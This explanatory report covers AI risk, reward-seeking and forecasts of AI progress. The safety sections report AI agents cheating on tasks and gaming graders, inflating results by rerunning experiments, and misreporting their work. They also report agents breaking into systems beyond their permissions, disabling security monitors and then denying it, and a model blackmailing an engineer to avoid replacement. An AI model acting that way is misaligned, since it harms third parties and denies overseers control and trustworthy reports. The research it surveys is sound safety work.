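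| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. But this honesty might disappear if the model concluded that nobody was grading it. A second test, in which the model had to falsify records to succeed, gave a similar result.

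The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew during training when the researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or invented European laws. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so it had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

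Reward hacking seems to strengthen a model's tendency to follow its grader's preferences. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. On one choice of style, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

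This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence of how common the problem is. The trend comes from a single training run of an older model, and most of the tasks were short. The invented documents may also have had side effects, because both sets made the early version break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, and they worry that safety training might partly teach models what safety graders look for. They did not test whether the safety training companies give their released models removes reward-seeking.

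### Cheating rates

Released models cheat, some far more than others. Gray Swan, a security startup, gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which they cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

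In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news report on iAfrica, also gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two of the most capable public models are near the bottom of this range, so cheating does not simply increase with ability.

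The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on hacking exercises with explicit rules, and every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend in cheating as models become more capable. The institute thinks the details of training matter a lot, which is encouraging because developers control them. When its staff asked the models about their cheating, though, the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

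A low rate can still mean many incidents. If agents did ten million tasks a day (an invented figure) and cheated on 0.8% of them, they would cheat 80,000 times a day. AISI also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stayed constant, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that are more damaging and harder to detect.

### The incidents of October 2026

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on a web tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal.

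Most of the cases involved persistence, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. For example, when a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found another way to make the server finish the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on random web pages. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample text and not trying to deceive anyone. The company also cautions that a model's own explanations cannot reliably establish its motives, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

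On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that during internal coding work, one agent had suppressed automatic security alerts and another had removed a safety monitor, then wrongly denied doing so. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's suggestion that this might be "benign" over-persistence, but OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

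On that reading, the agents weakened oversight without planning to escape it. Their behavior may be a mild case of what Omohundro described, in which an ordinary task gives an agent a reason to remove a safeguard. They may also have misread their instructions, which better training could fix. Two cases are too few to settle the question, and OpenAI is now testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

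More serious incidents had occurred earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Such events were therefore rare in the company's records, but the scan doesn't give a useful rate because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in.

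### From present models to superintelligence

The best-known evidence of an AI trying to avoid replacement comes from a staged test in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 read invented emails suggesting that a newer model would replace it, and in 84% of runs it threatened to leak an engineer's private information, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*. This looks like instrumental convergence, but Anthropic later concluded that the model had learned the behaviour from internet text about evil, self-interested AI, and it says newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If Anthropic is right, the test is weak evidence of what a model would work out for itself.

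Training can greatly reduce misbehaviour in tests. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), teaching o3 to reason about rules against deception cut its rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. Some serious failures remained, and OpenAI noted that the model may have become better at recognising tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although people usually expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its behaviour a lot. Current tests may therefore exaggerate some dangers. They also partly measure how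 a model responds to what the tester seems to want, which is a poor basis for predicting how a much more capable model would behave when nobody is checking.

Companies can still detect problems and act on them. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because it was more deceptive than earlier models in internal tests (Engadget, *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*). Current models cheat, exceed their permissions and misreport what they did, but none of these incidents shows a model pursuing a goal of its own from one task to the next. It is very hard to test whether a far more capable model would do so, because researchers cannot safely give an AI a real chance to take over, and a sufficiently capable one might recognise a fake chance.

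### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could also lose control gradually, because economies, states and cultures serve people partly out of dependence on them. Companies need workers and customers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, even if no AI ever disobeys an instruction.

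Each step in handing decisions to AI could be sensible for whoever takes it. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that moves slowly may fall behind its rivals. If wages collapsed as a result, governments would depend much more on taxing the owners of AI, because personal income taxes and social security contributions supply about half of tax revenue in rich countries. Those owners could use their wealth to influence politics and the media, and voters might then find it difficult to reverse the shift to AI.

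Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that people would lose control this way if developers could cheaply make every AI do what its user wants. People could ask their own AI systems to protect their interests and warn them if they were about to lose power. Greenblatt worries more about a small group of people using AI to seize power. A possible reply is that competition could prevent a company from leaving the race on its own, even if good advice helped it understand where the race leads. This reply is fairly strong for companies but weaker for governments, which can change the rules that everyone competes under.

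Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they keep their property, vote in large numbers and receive substantial pensions. But these societies still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire one day, and no society has yet had to decide how to treat a population it does not need at all.

Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible account of incentives, but there is much less direct evidence for their argument than for misaligned behaviour. Some people who reject the more dramatic scenario also support their argument. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, for example, find Yudkowsky and Soares too speculative and think the real danger is that people will gradually give up critical thinking.

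Overseeing AI is already among the jobs that people are handing over to AI. When Anthropic searched its 481 million transcripts for break-ins, an automated filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would have needed nearly 400 years to review them.

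## Why do other researchers expect slower change?

Many researchers expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but over several decades. They think people, companies and laws will adapt slowly however good AI becomes.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the fullest statement of this view. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

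### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into three stages. Invention produces methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion spreads those products through society, first as individuals learn to use them and then as organisations, professions and laws change around them. The legal review site Jotwell gives the example of a legal research tool, which a company might build on a new model within months. Law firms would still have to learn when to trust it, and courts might have to rewrite their rules.

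Safety concerns slow the later stages most. According to Prospect, the pair expect change to take decades in most fields partly because of their study of hospital trials. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a US hospital. Narayanan also uses self-driving cars as an example in a World Bank slide deck that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Prototypes finished a desert race in 2005, but Waymo did not open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020.

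In September 2025 the pair published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, where they put the thesis more sharply. They argue that a long chain of causes connects an increase in AI's abilities to any effect on society, and that most of the slow links lie outside the AI. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are clear. Earlier software also sped up many of the steps that AI speeds up now, so other steps are often the ones holding work back. In law and science, competition can absorb the gains, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings and the judgment comes no sooner.

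On this view, the speed of AI progress is weak evidence about the speed of social change. Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, because they had never predicted that AI would hit a wall. They said a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone trust their thesis less.

They also object to the usual evidence that AI is spreading at record speed. They argue that adoption should be measured by how many people use AI, for how long and for what, because a company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new ability overnight. In a 2024 survey, for example, a majority of US doctors said they used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

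ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, are a weaker example for these researchers' argument. Almost a year after the first of these models came out, fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of paying users used them on a given day, according to Narayanan's interview with O'Reilly. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A product change can remove this kind of barrier quickly, but probably not one that depends on a regulator or a hospital board.

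The guide treats safety as a separate argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that controlling it this way doesn't seem "particularly hard". They also think risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The events of 2026 count against both claims. The agents that took over OpenAI's evaluation cluster in July were still in testing, and other agents later weakened the company's internal monitoring. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the economic argument can hold even if the safety argument fails.

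### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and AI can do the steps that take up 80 of them. If AI does those steps ten times faster, they take 8 hours. The other steps still take 20 hours, so the whole job takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its steps instantly, the job would still take 20 hours, which is only five times faster.

In general,

speedup = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

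where *p* is the share of the original time that AI takes over and *s* is how many times faster it does that part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used it to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

| Share of the work AI takes over | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
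| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues apply the law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if many stubborn bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do would give only a small speedup overall. That is true if AI can do half the work, but if it can do 95%, the same speedup makes the research as a whole nearly 17 times faster.

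The maximum speedup grows as the unautomated share of the work shrinks. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles it, and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports Anthropic as saying that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its research. That figure can't be used as the unautomated share because it counts decisions rather than time, and one decision may have to wait for weeks of experiments. Tracking the automation of each research task would be a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* begins to do this by rating more than sixty tasks from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates them.

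The steps that remain are also likely to be ones that are hard to automate or speed up. AEI's *The economics of AI and the impending robot takeover* points out that truck drivers also load and unload cargo and check paperwork. A self-driving truck would still leave that work to be done. Other steps take time that a more capable AI can't shorten, such as a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years. The bottleneck argument is therefore strong for medicine, construction and government, but weaker for AI research, where the main constraint is the chips and time that experiments need.

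### Tests of AI doing research

In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues reported a test of whether agents could do a research project from start to finish. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents had six days, open web access, computing power and a budget of $3,000 for running the model. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

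The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they failed at deciding what was worth doing. They proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick trials on poor or artificial data. By the end of the first day they had given up their most ambitious aims, and they never fundamentally changed course again. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one stopped seven hours early.

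Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan are known for expecting this kind of result. They acknowledge this, and they recruited co-authors who disagree with them. Some of the failures might come from the software that manages the model's time and memory, and better software could fix them quite soon.

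Epoch AI's test, published in October, used a numerical score, so its results are harder to dismiss as a matter of taste. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models each had up to 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Epoch compared their methods with one that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved a negligible 2%.

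Both models inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5's reasoning describes this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would therefore have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of using AI for the work. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still couldn't match its result, so the difficulty lies in carrying out ideas as well as having them.

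In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models real tasks done by Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the standard for employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The top models averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

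A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still didn't meet the standard on any task. But Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, so the best score rose 17 points in about a month if the two rounds are comparable. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 65%, despite roughly tying with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmarks. This is good evidence that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a model does an actual job. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

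Other results are more favourable to AI. GPT-5.6 Sol did the later training of a smaller OpenAI model on its own, from a rather vague prompt. Claude Fable 5, which got 2% on Epoch's test, did better in a contest to train a small language model in fewer steps. In August it closed 82% of the gap between a starting point and the human record, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026).

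One possible explanation, from *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, is that some improvements are much deeper than others. The paper counts Muon as a deep one. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that adjusts a model during training. People invented it in 2024, and it cut training time by 21% in a similar contest. Agents are good at accumulating small gains when each attempt is quick to score. There is much less evidence so far that they can invent something like Muon, and nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on such inventions.

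### The contrast with mathematics

These failures are surprising next to AI's results in mathematics. In early 2026, the best Anthropic model scored below 10% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. A few months later, Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In November 2026, Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The blogger Zvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

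An AI that can do so much on problems like these probably has some ability to choose a promising direction or abandon a dead end. It probably does better in mathematics because the feedback is much better. A computer can check each step of a proof cheaply and with certainty, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and discard the ones that fail. A training experiment takes hours or days, costs money and gives a noisy result, and this noise is why the models in Epoch's test could gain from reruns. The only final check on a research paper is the judgement of other researchers.

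Much of the work in the economy, like a research paper, is harder to check than a proof. The quality of a business plan, a diagnosis or a new law emerges slowly, and sometimes never becomes clear. The results in mathematics are therefore strong evidence that AI can reason at a very high level, but fairly weak evidence that it will soon run a company. They also weaken the claim that today's AI lacks creativity in general.

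### The missing economic effects

The measured effect of AI on output per hour is small, which suggests that AI is not yet transforming work. Narayanan's 2025 slides cite an estimate that about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. The same estimate puts the productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI made people about 25% more productive while they were using it. That is useful to the worker, but the overall gain is hard to detect in a country's GDP because ordinary changes in trade or interest rates can move GDP by as much.

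This fits the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which most executives had seen no effect at their firms. Thompson notes that employment and pay are still rising even for radiologists, whom Hinton once expected AI to replace. Thompson also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish, not even translation or customer support.

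However, employment is a poor measure of what AI can do. If AI makes radiologists faster and cheaper, hospitals may order more scans and need just as many radiologists. Chollet's test is also very strict, because a job can change completely while a person still does 5% of it. Most available figures cover models from 2025 or earlier, which could not reliably finish a full day's work.

In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick suggests another reason for the small effects. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI if the definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. An AI could fully meet that definition and still face the bottlenecks in the table above.

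### Slow or delayed?

Small effects today are consistent with either slow or delayed transformation. AI could add a little to output each year for decades, or it could have almost no visible effect until it crosses some threshold, and then a large one soon afterwards.

Hong and colleagues' results show how a delay could come about. As an invented example, suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. An AI draft that meets 65% of the standard takes two hours to check and five to repair, so it saves three hours. A draft that meets 95% takes two hours to check and one to repair, so it saves seven. Once the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check its work, it saves all ten, so the last five points of quality save as much time as the first 65. Epoch has already reached this stage with basic chart-making. It dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable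 chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Amdahl's law gives the same pattern. If AI does its share of a job instantly, automating the first 80% makes the job five times faster, and automating the next 19% makes it another twenty times faster. A steady rise in what AI can do could therefore produce a sudden rise in output.

Electricity, the usual example of slow change, also raised productivity only after a delay. US factories first replaced their steam engines with large electric motors and gained little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Krugman warns against relying on this one case. The productivity boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s faded disappointingly early, and the great boom after the Second World War did not come from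 radical new technologies. So a delay does not guarantee a large eventual effect.

*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. That seems logically right, since exponential growth also starts slowly, but it doesn't show that later growth will be fast. For work done entirely on computers, the evidence so far fits a delay before fast change somewhat better, because AI's scores are rising quickly towards the point at which people stop checking its work. The evidence fits slow change better for work that involves patients, machinery or the law.

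### Trend lines and observed effects

Researchers who expect fast change rely mostly on trends. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, lists the length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate: about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. People who predicted that such trends would stop have often been wrong. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) recounts how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the trend was about to level off. That same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued it.

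But the measurements are becoming less certain as the tasks get longer. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, and METR judged that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible. A trend in task length also doesn't directly measure effects on hospitals or tax revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor put most weight on effects they can already observe and on how earlier technologies spread. The political theorists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, conclude that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about the history of technological change. This explains why the same adoption figures can make each camp more confident in its own view.

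The two sides partly agree about what would count as evidence. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast scenario *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, as a central point of disagreement. If agents kept failing at open-ended research for years, or automated it without speeding up progress, the *AI 2027* forecast would lose its main support. Narayanan and Kapoor say self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the bottlenecks lie outside the AI. But in a footnote to their guide, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved, and that if they are wrong, they expect to be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

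They also make the narrower prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For AI research, they plan to repeat the test regularly with unpublished papers. Google has its own thresholds for automated and accelerated AI research, and its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google would report crossing one of them by the end of 2027.

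## How do models and trend lines produce dates?

Most calculated dates for advanced AI come from extending a trend. The forecaster picks something that has grown steadily, such as computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete, decides how much of it a certain kind of AI would need, and works out when the trend will reach that level. Past data are fairly good for estimating the growth rate, but they are a poor guide to the level needed because nobody has yet built the AI in question.

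### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating when developers could afford the computation to train it. Cotra's draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, was probably the most influential forecast of its kind for several years, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

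Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra took reference points, or anchors, from biology. A low anchor, about 10²⁴ operations, is what a person's brain would use by the age of thirty (roughly a billion seconds) if it does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A high anchor, about 10⁴¹, is the number of operations in animals' nervous systems over the whole course of evolution. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a 2020-style neural network would need if running it took about as much computing power as a brain.

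The second step was to project how much computation developers could afford. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of US GDP. The computation a dollar buys would double every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The forecast date for each anchor is when developers could first afford the computation it requires. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility and got a median of about 2050.

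While all three trends hold, the wait is

years = log₂(needed / affordable) / (*m* + *h* + *a*)

where *m*, *h* and *a* are the doublings per year from money, hardware and algorithms. Suppose that training some AI would take a million times more computation than anyone can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings. Cotra's rates add up to about 1.3 doublings a year, so the gap closes in about 15 years.

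Cotra's biggest mistake was her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She started from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved about every 16 months since 2012, but she then chose a slower rate. As one participant in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten points out, no other study of this rate existed at the time, and even rounding the rate up would have given too late a date.

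Later estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

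Changing only this rate in the example above has a large effect:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Where the rate comes from | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Cotra's assumption | 15 |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers | 12 |
| 3-fold | The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use | 8 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6 |

Another participant in the same discussion suspects that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other input if this one had been higher. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and said the change came mostly from further thought and conversation, not from events. The revision shows that a reasonable person could run the same model with different inputs and get a date a decade earlier. It doesn't show bias, and the suspicion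 is nearly impossible to test.

The assumption that a brain indicates how much training an AI needs is weaker still. The low and high anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Moving from the low anchor to the high one delays the date by about 43 years at Cotra's rates, even without the limit on spending, but by only 16 years at Ho and colleagues' rate for algorithms. Faster progress therefore makes the choice of anchor matter less, though that choice is still the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

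Kaplan also describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, a shortage of chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, which is a problem for any model that adds up separate trends. Compute-based models are still in use, and Sarma and colleagues report that the models' central estimates now fall in the 2030s.

### How METR measures a time horizon

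Cotra's method needs a guess about how computation turns into ability. Forecasters can avoid that guess by extending a trend in ability itself, but ordinary benchmarks make this difficult. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI models soon get nearly everything right on a test, and that nobody can compare their scores on its harder replacement with the old ones. METR's solution was to grade every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

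METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Staff check the runs for cheating.
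3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

*P* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*]

where *t* is the length of the task for a person, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to readers of the forum LessWrong. Those two numbers imply that *k* is about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks, and would reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take a person about 30 seconds.

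METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR (2026) estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no broken ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

The 50% horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The chance of success also varies between tasks, and is not 50% on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

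### From a trend to a date

METR (2026) found that the longest horizon among available models doubled every 196 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the doubling time had since fallen to about 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year, and a 3.6-month one by about 10.

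The time to reach a longer horizon is

months = *D* × log₂(target / present horizon)

where *D* is the doubling time in months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and a working month about 167.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if *D* = 3.6 | Wait if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 2,000 hours | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

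To turn this arithmetic into a forecast, a forecaster has to argue that the trend will continue, that the horizon means the same thing at 2,000 hours as at two, and that an AI with such a horizon could do what the forecast predicts.

The case for the trend continuing is reasonably good. METR found that exponential growth fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than straight-line growth or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It also saw no sign of the levelling-off that would suggest an S-shaped curve. But an S-curve looks exponential at first, so METR could hardly have detected an approaching limit from these data.

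Some measurement errors have little effect on forecast dates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that would change the date by only about four months. The analysis could not rule out a more serious error, that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the doubling time would be wrong.

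Estimates for single models are much less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. The older task set had too few long tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on that set are unreliable.

### What a longer horizon means

Each doubling of an AI's time horizon may not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

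Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 probably came from an easy stretch of the scale. But horizons kept growing about as fast after models left that stretch, which suggests that the underlying ability was improving faster than before. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no measure of AI ability has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. If so, there is no clear answer to whether AI ability itself grows exponentially, but forecasters can still ask when the measured horizon will pass a given length.

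A 2,000-hour horizon is hard to define. METR calls it "fraught" to speculate about horizons of months or years, because all the tasks in the suite it used are self-contained, while most human work that takes months requires collaboration. A long task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could give quite different trends.

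METR's contractors also start with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who knows the project would need less than eight hours for an eight-hour task. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic grading. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in several measures of AI ability is mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

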